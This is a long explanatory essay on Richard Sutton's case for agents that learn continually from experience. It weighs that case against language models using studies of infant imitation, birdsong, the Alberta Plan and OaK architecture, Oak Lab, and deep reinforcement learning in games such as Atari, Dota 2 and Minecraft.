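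So next-state prediction can lead a transformer to a physical law. But the researchers already knew which law they were looking for, which made it easier to see what the network lacked. Sutton told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well, and that when one does, it is because people have adjusted the design until it did. The orbit experiments fit that description. But Sutton means this as a criticism of all deep learning, including the networks that reinforcement learning uses.

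### Must the weights change?

The last step of Sutton's argument concerns surprise. Patel said that a language model can predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that the model is only responding to a question. He argued that it hasn't made a substantive prediction, because nothing in the model changes if the user says something else.

During pretraining, an unexpected token changes a language model because it produces a large loss. Developers can also train a model on unexpected results of its actions. In *WMLLM* (2026), a language model searching for solutions to optimisation problems predicts how well each one will do before trying it, and the error in its prediction becomes part of the training signal. Language models can learn this way while training continues, so the dispute is about what happens when it stops.

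Patel replied that models still adapt in context. A model working on a mathematics problem may write that its approach is wrong and try another. Whether this counts as learning depends on the definition, and Sutton has supported both views. In a footnote to their chapter, Silver and Sutton define a reinforcement-learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, and say that the adaptation "may happen by any means", including in context. By that definition, a model that reads an error message and corrects its program has learned from experience. But when Sonya Huang raised in-context learning and stored memories on Sequoia's podcast, Sutton dismissed them because the weights stay the same.

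The two positions are compatible if context allows some learning but not enough. Sutton insists on learning in the weights because changes to the weights produced all the concepts a language model has, and he doesn't want that process to happen only once. Javed told Sequoia that new context changes a model's state, and that the model responds as it has already learned to respond to such states. He is happy for some knowledge to stay in the context. To illustrate what context can't do, he describes a person who loses the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. The brain has replaced something that had been true for decades and that everything else about walking depended on.

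In the experiment by Li and colleagues, putting three examples in the context raised Claude's score on the science tasks by 16 points and GPT-5's score on the adventure games from 9% to 44%, with no change to the weights. With three examples, no model got past 67% in the online shop, and every model stayed at zero with the software tools. Training the weights did better in all five environments, but it used tens of thousands of examples instead of three. In the shop, the model often lacked a fact, such as which products a search would return, and putting real search results in the context largely solved the problem. Context seems well suited to facts about a particular situation, and training to patterns that take thousands of cases to learn.

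Context is also limited in size. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large for a single prompt, so selecting parts of it in advance can omit information that determines an action's effect. For example, changing one file in a large program may break another file that the prompt doesn't include. One remedy is a memory outside the network. *MemWM* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts and rules from its past interactions, stores them, and retrieves the relevant ones before predicting the result of an action. This memory can grow for as long as the agent works, but the network's weights don't change, so it can use a new rule only if those weights already enable it to interpret the rule.

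Cursor's Tab shows that a company can also keep changing the weights of a model in use. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, because an older version's choices are a poor guide to how the new one will behave. Jackson and colleagues therefore release a version, collect programmers' responses and use them to train the next one, a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours. For Composer it takes about five hours, including tests for whether the new version is worse at anything. In a comparison with real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

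Javed accepts both as examples of continual learning, so even Oak Lab doesn't hold that language models are incapable of it. He objects that Cursor pools many people's responses and makes one update for all of them. He wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" about what it should learn. Pooling has a technical purpose. Cursor says that its reward signal is noisy and needs large batches, and Javed says that updating a whole network on a single example damages what it had already learned, a problem that Oak Lab hopes to solve with new algorithms. Until someone solves it, a model like Tab will learn mainly what programmers in general accept, and will be slow to adapt to one who likes things done differently. Cursor is looking into versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would narrow the gap but still not give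 each user a model that learns from them alone.

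## Do animals and children learn by imitation?

Sutton's idea of an agent that never stops learning comes from animals. He told Patel that squirrels learn all about the world without going to school, and that if we understood a squirrel we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. He called language "a small veneer".

Sutton argues that supervised learning does not happen in nature. It needs someone to supply the learner's correct output, and an animal's output is muscle movement. An infant waves its hands and moves its eyes, but nobody shows it which muscles to tighten. On Sequoia's podcast, Sutton gave the example of a pupil who learns that the capital of France is Paris. The pupil hears the word but has to find the mouth movements that produce it. Javed added that a teacher couldn't supply those movements, because the same movements in another person's mouth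 would make a different sound.

Sutton also told Patel that psychologists recognise basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation", except perhaps in some extreme human cases. Patel had said that children watch people and try to say the same words. Sutton asked, "What about the first six months?" Patel replied that babies imitate even then, by trying to shape their mouths like their mother's.

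### Newborns

Copying a facial expression is hard for a baby because it has to match a movement it sees on someone else's face with one it can only feel on its own. Psychologists used to think that infants couldn't do this before about eight months. *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1977) reported that babies two to three weeks old could.

In one of Meltzoff and Moore's experiments, 12 infants sucked on a dummy while an adult either stuck out his tongue or opened his mouth. The adult then made his face blank and removed the dummy, and a camera filmed the baby for two and a half minutes. An assistant counted each baby's movements without knowing which gesture it had seen. The babies made each gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing the other. Because both gestures involved a moving face, excitement at seeing one could not explain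 the difference. Meltzoff and Moore concluded that people are born with the ability to match what they see with what they feel.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks. They showed each infant nine gestures and two moving objects. The infants did not make any gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing every one of the alternatives. At one and nine weeks, they stuck out their tongues more often after seeing an adult do so than after seeing an open mouth, so a study with only that comparison would have reported imitation. The difference disappeared when the comparison was a happy face. The researchers suggest that imitation begins at about six to eight months.

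Thirteen researchers (Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues, 2018) replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listing 11 flaws in the study's design. For example, the adult demonstrated each gesture for 30 seconds at most, some babies were drowsy, and newborns can't physically make the "ee" sound that the study expected them to copy. They re-analysed the data and found that infants copied an adult sticking out their tongue at all four ages. But babies also stick out their tongues when something excites them, so this gesture is weak evidence on its own. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, reported that 42 newborns up to three days old copied head and finger movements too.

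Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, combined 336 results from 33 samples of newborns. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.68 standard deviations, but the results varied widely. None of the 13 differences in method they tested explained the variation, but which research group ran the study did. Davis and colleagues, who had all worked on the 2016 study, leave open whether some groups use an effective technique that nobody has identified, or whether newborns don't imitate at all and the positive results come from researchers' freedom in how they collect and analyse data.

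Neither view of newborn imitation contradicts Sutton's claim about supervised learning. Even Meltzoff and Moore don't think anyone tells the baby which muscles to move. They think the baby compares how its own movement feels with what it saw, and adjusts until the two match. Sutton's broader claim is harder to defend, because both sides accept that children imitate by late in their first year. They disagree about whether children are born with the ability.

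If children have to learn to imitate, how they learn is also unclear. One theory is that they come to associate the sight of a movement with the feel of making it. If so, a mirror should help. In *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026) gave four-month-olds daily time in front of a mirror. Afterwards, the brain area that handles movement and touch responded more strongly when the babies watched facial actions, but they copied faces no more than before.

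### Birdsong

A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor, usually by the age of 35 days. He then practises until his own song settles at about 90 days old. He isn't fed for singing well, so, as *Correctness is its own reward* explains, he has to construct his own reward by comparing what he hears himself sing with the tutor's song he remembers.

The brain chemical dopamine appears to carry the result of that comparison. In animals working for food or juice, dopamine cells fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like the error term in temporal-difference learning. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, tested whether this also happens when birds sing. They played a brief sound over one syllable in nearly half of an adult finch's songs, so that the bird heard what sounded like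 its own mistake. In 17 of the 125 neurons they recorded, firing fell by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable and rose by 77% when the syllable came out clean. These 17 included 13 of the 14 neurons they had confirmed were connected to Area X, a brain region finches need to learn song.

The distortion made no difference when the researchers played the recordings to a bird that wasn't singing, so the neurons weren't just reacting to an unpleasant noise. Their response also depended on expectation, since a clean rendition raised firing by 67% if the researchers distorted that syllable about half the time, but by only 22% if they distorted it a fifth of the time.

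Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, then followed six young finches as they learned. They scored each attempt at a syllable by how close it came to the version the bird eventually sang as an adult. The dopamine signal fitted this pattern:

error = quality of this attempt − weighted average quality of recent attempts

If a bird's recent attempts average 0.6 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, an attempt at 0.7 gives an error of +0.1 and dopamine rises. A few weeks later, when the average is 0.8, an attempt at 0.7 gives an error of −0.1 and dopamine falls. The standard rises as the bird improves. Dopamine rose after relatively good attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after relatively poor ones for all 25. Over the next several hundred attempts, the song tended to change in the direction that had come with more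 dopamine.

That is what reinforcement learning predicts, but Kasdin and colleagues say that proving dopamine causes the learning will require switching it on or off in young birds. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (Xiao and Roberts, 2026) already provides causal evidence from adults. Blocking dopamine signals at the start of song sequences made the birds' songs gradually deteriorate. This shows that finches need dopamine to keep a song they have learned, but not that they need it to learn one.

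So a finch needs both imitation and reinforcement to learn its song. Language models also combine the two, but differently. Pretraining on text gives a network a policy, which reinforcement learning then improves. Hearing a tutor gives a finch a standard for judging its attempts, but not the movements needed to meet it. The reward model in RLHF is a closer parallel because it is also a learned standard, although it is learned from people's choices between answers.

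### Skills that nobody can work out alone

Patel gave Sutton a human example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from finding the seal to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. No one could work all this out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders, perhaps with small changes, and the knowledge builds up over generations. Sutton said he thinks about it the same way, but that it is still "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning, prediction learning".

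*The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2015) gives an example that fits this view less well. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make it safe by scraping, grating and washing it, then waiting several days before cooking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but people who eat badly processed manioc may develop chronic poisoning years later. Someone learning by trial and error would probably skip the extra steps, because that saves hours of work and seems harmless. Temporal-difference learning can handle a late reward if there are signs of progress along the way, but here there are almost none. A person who copies the whole procedure stays healthy without understanding why it works.

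Children do copy in this way. In an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005), a person poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, which achieved nothing, and then used the stick through an opening in the front to get a reward out. When the box was opaque, young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children copied both steps. When it was transparent, so that the first step was visibly useless, the chimpanzees tended to skip that step but the children kept copying it. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007) found that children did it even after being told to leave out unnecessary steps. Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli (2010) also found it among children in Bushman communities in southern Africa, so it is not just a product of Western schooling. According to Davis and colleagues, great apes usually try to reproduce the result of an action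 rather than the exact movements.

Over-imitation fits Henrich's theory, because a child who copies everything will also copy the steps whose purpose nobody knows. But children may over-imitate for social reasons, such as wanting to please the adult or thinking the useless step is a rule. The experiments show that children copy faithfully, but they provide less evidence of how much of a difficult skill children learn that way, since a hunter who has watched his elders throw a harpoon still has to practise.

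Adults also teach children directly. *The development of social learning* describes how babies who can't yet speak follow an adult's gaze to find out which object a new word refers to. The baby sees an object and hears its name, which together are very close to a labelled example. Sutton would probably call this prediction, because the baby is learning that one event goes with another. If so, his claim that animals never learn by supervised learning is partly a matter of definition.

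Whether imitation is "a small thing" depends on what one wants to explain. Patel wanted to know how people can reach the moon when no other animal can. Sutton finds what people share with animals more interesting. In 2026 he agreed with Alfred Lin, Sequoia's other interviewer, that the human brain has stayed fundamentally the same for 10,000 years, and he called learning from others "extremely important". If the brain hasn't changed, most of the difference between a Stone Age hunter and a rocket engineer comes from what other people taught them, so imitation has had enormous effects even if it is a small addition to the way animals learn.

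### What animals are born with

Foals walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how from scratch by trial and error. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. One of his examples is the squirrel, Sutton's favourite animal, which can jump from tree to tree within months of birth. Zador doubts that it could learn so much so quickly unless its brain was already wired to do so.

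The genome can't contain a complete wiring plan, however. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with perhaps 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 million billion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He concludes that the genome contains compact rules for building a brain, which give the animal some abilities at birth and help it learn others quickly.

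Zebra finches learn only part of their song by imitation. Makoto Araki and colleagues (2016) had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches. The young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the timing of zebra finch song.

If Zador is right, an agent that starts from random weights, as Silver's investors say his agent will, is a poor copy of an animal, because an animal's learning builds on hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Karpathy compares pretraining with evolution for this reason. Sutton can accept much of this, since he doesn't object in principle to prior knowledge. He can also point out that evolution involved no imitation. It kept the variations that worked, which is closer to trial and error than to learning from text. Inborn ability is therefore evidence that a learner benefits from a good prior, but not that the prior should come from human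 text.

### From animals to machines

Sutton told Sequoia that animal learning is an inspiration for AI, not a constraint on it. Squirrels show that a system can find its way around a complicated world without language. But every squirrel inherits a brain that evolution has already shaped, so squirrels aren't evidence that a machine could do the same from random weights in a reasonable time.

The absence of supervised learning in animals doesn't show that it is a bad way to learn. Sutton explains that nobody could give an animal examples of how to move its muscles. Language models don't face that obstacle, because they produce text and people have already written trillions of words of it. Robots needn't face it either. A person can steer a robot arm through a task by remote control while a computer records the command sent to each motor. The robot can then train on these recorded commands,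 a kind of example that infants never get.

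## What would an agent that learns from its own experience look like?

A robot that trains on a person's recorded commands depends on that person to decide what it will learn. Silver and Sutton want agents that gather their own data. Their chapter lists four features such agents should have, but describes no working agent with all four. Sutton's research group in Alberta has published a more detailed design, but much of it hasn't been built yet.

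### Four features

The agent learns from one long stream of experience, as people and animals do over years. When Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025, conversations with language models were typically short, and little or nothing carried over from one to the next. The model was meant only to give a good answer within the current conversation. An agent with a long stream can take a step that does some harm at first but helps later, as a language tutor does by sending a fluent but careless pupil back to basic grammar.

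The agent also acts in the world directly. Silver and Sutton call text a privileged channel, because animals have nothing like it. People talk with the same muscles and senses they use for everything else. Language models had already begun to run code and to operate computers through the screen, and Silver and Sutton expect agents to control telescopes and laboratory robots too. But the agent doesn't need a body. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton said an agent could work entirely on the internet, for example by learning to route data packets better.

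The agent's rewards come from the results of its actions. Silver and Sutton name more than twenty possible reward signals, including profit, exam results and energy consumption, and sketch a scheme in which the user's goal determines how a neural network combines them.

The last feature is that the agent would learn how to think from experience. Reasoning models write out their thoughts in human language before they answer. In principle, a model that can add tokens to its own context and read them back can carry out any algorithm. But Silver and Sutton argue that human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thinking, and that a model trained to imitate human reasoning will also pick up human mistakes. They expect an agent that learns from experience to find better methods, perhaps ones that calculate with continuous quantities instead of words. They also want it to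 plan with a world model.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these features carry risks. An agent that pursues a goal on its own for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it, which a fixed system can't do.

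### A health assistant

The chapter's running example is a health assistant that is connected to a user's wearable devices and follows her sleep, activity and diet for many months. She tells it to improve her fitness, and its reward becomes some combination of her resting heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. Before it recommends a gym or a health podcast, its world model predicts how each suggestion would affect those numbers and what she would say in reply.

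Suppose the assistant predicts that regular gym visits would lower her resting heart rate by 3 beats per minute over two months, but estimates only a 20% chance that she will go. The expected improvement is 0.6 beats. It predicts that following a podcast's advice to walk more would lower her heart rate by only 1 beat, but estimates an 80% chance that she will do it. The expected improvement is then 0.8 beats, so the assistant recommends the podcast. An expert comparing the two suggestions might well prefer the gym. If her heart rate hasn't changed after two months, the assistant corrects its world model and tries something else.

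A personal agent in 2026 can do part of this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Anthropic's Claude stores information about a user from chats in a separate database, which it can consult later. With access to her wearable, a similar assistant could note that she ignored the podcast and suggest swimming the next time. Even that might count as learning from experience by Silver and Sutton's broad definition. But the assistant's weights stay the same, so the failure doesn't make it better at judging what will get people to exercise. It also has no reward that depends on her heart rate. It tries to give a helpful answer, as it was trained to, whether or not she gets fitter.

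Cursor has shown that a company can update a model from its users' reactions within hours, but a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion in seconds. The health assistant has to wait two months to find out whether one podcast worked, so it can test six ideas a year. Each result is also uncertain, because the user may have changed jobs in the meantime. Silver and Sutton see an advantage in such delays, which they think may naturally slow AI that improves itself. A drug trial, for example, takes time however good the drug's designer is.

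But an assistant that starts with no knowledge of medicine would be nearly useless to the user. It would need data from many other people or a good prior, and the chapter allows for a prior. Silver and Sutton write that an agent may use "internal LLM computations" (LLM means large language model) to choose each action while it plans, or to simulate and evaluate the results. A language model trained on text about exercise could supply the first estimate of 3 beats per minute, which the user's own readings would then correct. Such an agent is hard to distinguish from what Patel and Karpathy want. Silver and Sutton even write that today's technology, with the right algorithms, "already provides a sufficiently powerful foundation" for their four features. The designs Sutton himself works on rely much less on existing technology.

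### The Alberta Plan

In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) start from the same four-part agent that Sutton later described to Patel. It has perception, a policy, a value function and a world model, which they call a transition model. Such an agent might control a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. The robot's camera shows only a closed lift door, but the state that perception produces should also include that the robot pressed the call button five seconds ago.

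Perception, the policy and the value function run at every time step. Planning with the transition model runs in the background and may take many steps to finish. When the agent has to act before planning finishes, its policy can select a harmless action until a better plan is ready, much as a chess player waits to move until she is sure.

All four parts learn at every step, with no separate training phase. Sutton and colleagues call this temporal uniformity. It rules out pretraining, although they allow that there may be good reasons to break the rule. They also give low priority to methods that rely on human knowledge, in keeping with the bitter lesson.

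The plan sets out twelve steps, which Sutton and colleagues expected to take five to ten years. In step 1 the agent learns which of its given features, the quantities it computes from its observations and uses to make predictions, are useful. In step 2 it builds new ones. Steps 3 to 6 extend this to predicting and controlling a stream that never ends. Steps 7 to 9 add planning and include a first complete agent, which can predict only one time step ahead. Steps 10 and 11 allow it to plan over longer periods. In step 12 the agent helps a person or another agent to think and decide. Researchers can start at any step, and several in Alberta have already worked on the later ones.

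An endless stream changes the mathematics. Most RL systems practise on tasks that stop and restart, like games. An agent that never restarts can aim for the highest average reward per step instead of a discounted return. It keeps a running estimate of that average, r̄, and subtracts it from each reward, so the error in temporal-difference learning becomes

r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

If the robot has been earning 2 points a minute and earns 3 in the next minute, that minute counts as +1. If it earns only 1, the minute counts as −1, even though the reward was positive.

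In 2022, Sutton and colleagues considered value functions and policies the best-understood parts of an agent and perception probably the least understood. Researchers can design perception by hand for a particular task, for instance by giving an Atari-playing agent the last four frames of the game. How an agent should learn its own perception was still an open question.

### OaK, an agent that sets its own problems

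Step 11 is an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a policy for acting together with a condition for stopping, such as "walk to the door, and stop when you get there". The knowledge is what the agent has learned about where each option leads.

Sutton's summary of the design, in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), gives it three special features. Every part learns continually, every weight has its own step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions in a cycle of five stages. This is how one cycle might go for the parcel robot, if it earns 10 points for each delivery and loses 0.1 for every second it takes:

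1. It constructs a feature. From simpler features, such as edges and distances, it builds one that is high when an open lift is in front of it.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature high. While it works on the subproblem it still receives its usual rewards and penalties, and it gets a bonus of, say, 5 points if it stops when the lift is open. An attempt that takes 20 seconds scores 5 − 2 = 3. If the robot also drops the parcel, at a cost of 4 points, the attempt scores −1.
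3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem. By trial and error, it learns to roll to the button, press it, wait with the parcel held safely, and stop when the doors open.
4. It learns a model of the option. From the entrance hall, the option usually ends after 20 seconds in front of an open lift, at a cost of 2 points.
5. It plans with the model. Suppose the robot also has an option for riding the lift, which takes 10 seconds and costs 1 point. A delivery by lift should then bring 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 points. The ramp takes 50 seconds and would bring only 5, so the robot takes the lift.

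If the robot acts ten times a second, the trip by lift takes 300 actions. With a model that looks one action ahead, the robot would have to chain 300 predictions together, and a small error in each would affect all the later ones. With options, it needs only two predictions.

The robot then starts again with a richer set of features. The feature "an open lift that is going up" can build on "an open lift" and lead to a more useful skill. OaK also tracks how useful everything is. If the robot never uses an option's model in its plans, it eventually deletes the model, the option and the subproblem, which frees resources for another feature. Sutton and colleagues want the agent to combine options too, as a pianist combines notes into a chord. The robot might combine an option for keeping the parcel level with one for reaching the button quickly.

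Sutton thinks children learn in a similar way. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he showed a video of a baby going from toy to toy and described the problems it seemed to be setting itself, such as how to make a toy repeat a sound. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody could build in all the possible subproblems. He hopes the core of such an agent will fit into about five pages of code.

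### The missing methods

Some stages of the cycle already work on a small scale, including using reinforcement learning to turn a subproblem into an option. The experiments in *A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) included a small grid of four rooms and a simulated pinball table. An agent practised reaching each of several subgoals until it had a policy for doing so. On the pinball table, the researchers kept a policy once it could reach its subgoal in fewer than 50 steps on average.

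Constructing the features is much harder. In the lift example, a person who knows about lifts chose the feature. A robot that had to construct its own from 1,000 simple on-or-off features could combine them into about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Nearly all would be useless, like "the floor is shiny and the battery is below 40%". The robot can't practise a subproblem for each one, so it has to guess which are promising before it knows what they are good for. According to The Tech, generating new features from existing ones is one of two technical problems researchers still have to solve before they can build OaK.

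The other is reliable continual learning, which affects every stage. Each option, model and value function depends on features that keep changing, so the robot has to relearn them constantly without losing what still works. Conventional deep networks tend to forget old skills in these conditions, or gradually lose the ability to learn. Sutton told the audience at MIT that solutions are beginning to take shape, but "we don't have it yet", and he gave this as the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples of OaK.

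The other stages aren't finished either. In 2022, Sutton and colleagues wrote that the idea of learning a model of an option was clear, but that doing it was difficult and had been little explored. They said it was still unclear how to plan well when the models are only approximate, the options take varying amounts of time and chance affects the outcome. The robot's choice between 7 points and 5 is simple only because its two models are accurate and it has no other options to compare.

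OaK is a research programme, and nobody has yet shown that it works in a complicated world. The design may still be right, since it depends on parts that don't exist yet, but for now Sutton can't point to a working alternative when he argues against language models.

### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to supply the missing parts, starting with continual learning. Sutton said on Sequoia's podcast that continual learning is almost the most important part of the Alberta Plan because it makes everything else possible. He wants to give each weight its own step size and combine this with continual backpropagation, which keeps adding new random units to a network. He hopes this will produce "massively superior continual deep learning" in the next couple of years.

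The lab's first research post concerns the step sizes. As The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* explains, standard training spreads the blame for each error across all of a network's weights. If the error was just noise, the network learns the noise. Sutton published a remedy called IDBD in 1992, which gives each weight a step size of its own and adjusts it as learning goes on. In the version that *Learning to Forget* (2026) sets out, the rule for a simple predictor is

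β ← β + θ × δ × x × h

α = e^β

Here α is the weight's step size, δ is the error in the latest prediction, x is the input that the weight multiplies, θ is a small constant, and h is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. The step size grows if the latest error pushes the weight in the same direction as those changes, and shrinks if it pushes the weight in the opposite direction. With θ at 0.1, δ at 2, x at 1 and h at 0.5, β rises by 0.1 and the step size grows by about 10%. If h were −0.5, the step size would shrink by about 10%.

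When the world changes, a weight on a useful input tends to need several changes in the same direction, so its step size stays large enough to keep up. Noise pushes the weight on a useless input back and forth, so its step size shrinks and the weight soon barely moves. Small step sizes also keep new examples from overwriting old knowledge. Oak Lab's new version, NetworkIDBD, extends this rule for setting step sizes to neural networks. In the lab's tests, it learned the real pattern in data where noise overwhelmed standard gradient descent. The result bears on the earliest steps of the Alberta Plan, which deal with prediction, and doesn't yet involve an agent that plans or sets itself problems.

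Javed doesn't think developers could just start updating an existing language model with these algorithms. The step sizes have to be learned along with everything else, so someone would need to train a new foundation model from scratch. He expects the new methods to perform worse than current ones at first, and thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that.

The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab's algorithms save computation by learning from each moment as it happens, without storing or replaying data. Javed told Sequoia that the goal is impossible with current technology, since just holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. If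 the agent acted ten times a second and updated every weight each time, it would have two trillionths of a joule to update each weight.

Sutton is counting on better hardware. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 by 2036. Javed gave a range of five to ten years, but efficiency would improve only tenfold in five years, so to reach 20 watts by then, Oak Lab would have to get down to 200 watts with today's chips. Javed thinks the right algorithms could already do better than 2,000 watts, but the lab hasn't demonstrated this.

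### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is working on a much larger scale than Javed, who plans to start with a handful of people and grow slowly. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, and in September 2026 it added six "cofounders" from Google DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the venture firm Flying Fish. The company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). It doesn't appear to have published any research results yet.

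The planned system is a "superlearner", which Huang and Lin describe as discovering all its knowledge through its own experience, "from elementary motor skills to profound intellectual breakthroughs". This standard is stricter than Oak Lab's. Javed accepts pretraining, and he told Sequoia that an agent's experience should include contact with human culture. An Oak Lab agent could therefore read a physics textbook, while a superlearner would have to work out the physics for itself. The standard is also stricter than the one in Silver's own chapter, which allows a language model to help with planning.

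The companies may also differ about where an agent should learn. Huang and Lin write that the superlearner will learn "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like a simulation. That would suit Ineffable, because Kahn reports that it wants to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, which practised in games that a computer could run millions of times. A simulated world would also avoid the health assistant's long wait for results. But Sutton and Javed's objections to human-built simulators would apply to it, and the agents of the era of simulation never progressed from simulators to open-ended problems. Ineffable would need either a simulation rich enough to prepare an agent for such problems or an agent that keeps learning after it leaves the simulation.

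## How far has learning from scratch got beyond board games?

Ineffable's plan for a simulated training world follows a decade in which agents learned games and physical skills starting from random weights. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses many-layered neural networks as policies and value functions, has worked many times in video games and robotics, where nobody gives the agent the rules. But agents have usually learned one task at a time and needed far more practice than a person does.

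### Atari

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a deep Q-network, or DQN, on 49 Atari 2600 games. The network received the last few frames of the screen and estimated the return for each joystick action. Its reward was the change in the score, which the researchers recorded only as +1, 0 or −1 so the same settings would suit every game. After about 38 days of play per game, DQN reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. The tester had practised each game for about two hours.

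DQN doesn't plan. AlphaZero plans by searching through possible moves, using rules its programmers gave it. An agent that sees only a screen has no such rules. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, learned a model to search with. The model predicts only what it needs to choose an action: the next reward, the value of the resulting state and which actions look promising there. It doesn't predict the screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record on 57 Atari games. It is also a counterexample to Sutton's remark on Sequoia's podcast that nobody had yet learned a model and then planned with it.

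Agent57, another DeepMind system from 2020, was the first to beat the standard human score on all 57 games. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, or more than 40 years of play at 60 frames a second. By 2022 Steven Kapturowski and colleagues had cut this to 390 million frames, about 75 days.

### Dota 2, Stratego and Gran Turismo

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five, by playing against itself for the equivalent of 45,000 years over ten months. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. Besides rewarding it for winning, OpenAI's staff added smaller rewards for things like gold, kills and destroyed towers, because they knew these help a team win. They also limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters, and the agent read the state of the game from a software interface instead of the screen.

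DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego, in which players can't see which enemy piece is which, entirely through self-play, with the result of each game as its only reward. Julien Perolat and colleagues reported in 2022 that it won 84% of its games against expert players on the Gravon website, which put it among the site's top three players of all time. It was still not better than the best human players. In November 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues built a system that surpassed them by a wide margin, using self-play and search during the game. It cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier attempts had cost millions.

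GT Sophy, Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo, earned reward for progress along the track and lost it for leaving the track or hitting things. Sony couldn't speed the game up, so it trained the agent on many PlayStation consoles at once. According to Peter Wurman and colleagues (2022), GT Sophy was faster than 95% of human players within a day or two, but its lap times kept improving until it had driven for about 45,000 hours. In October 2021, a team of four copies beat four of the world's best drivers by 104 points to 52. Sony later added a version of it to Gran Turismo 7 as an opponent.

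### Minecraft

Minecraft is harder to learn because a player must complete many steps before achieving anything valuable. Each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone to make a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron to make an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. An agent that presses random keys will sometimes cut a log, but it will practically never complete the whole sequence.

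OpenAI first got round this with human video. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Bowen Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse. One network learned from these recordings to work out which keys a player had pressed between frames. It then labelled 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled play. The researchers then trained this second network with RL, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. An agent trained with the same RL from random weights earned almost no reward. Karpathy's web-page agent at OpenAI had failed for the same reason.

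Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, then reported the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch. *Nature* published the work in 2025. Their system, DreamerV3, has a world model, a value function and a policy, which all learn while the agent plays:

1. The world model compresses each observation into a short code. It learns to reconstruct the observation from the code, and to predict the next code and the reward from the present code and the agent's action.
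2. The policy and value function practise inside these predictions. Starting from the code of a moment that really occurred, the policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the policy chooses again, for 15 steps.
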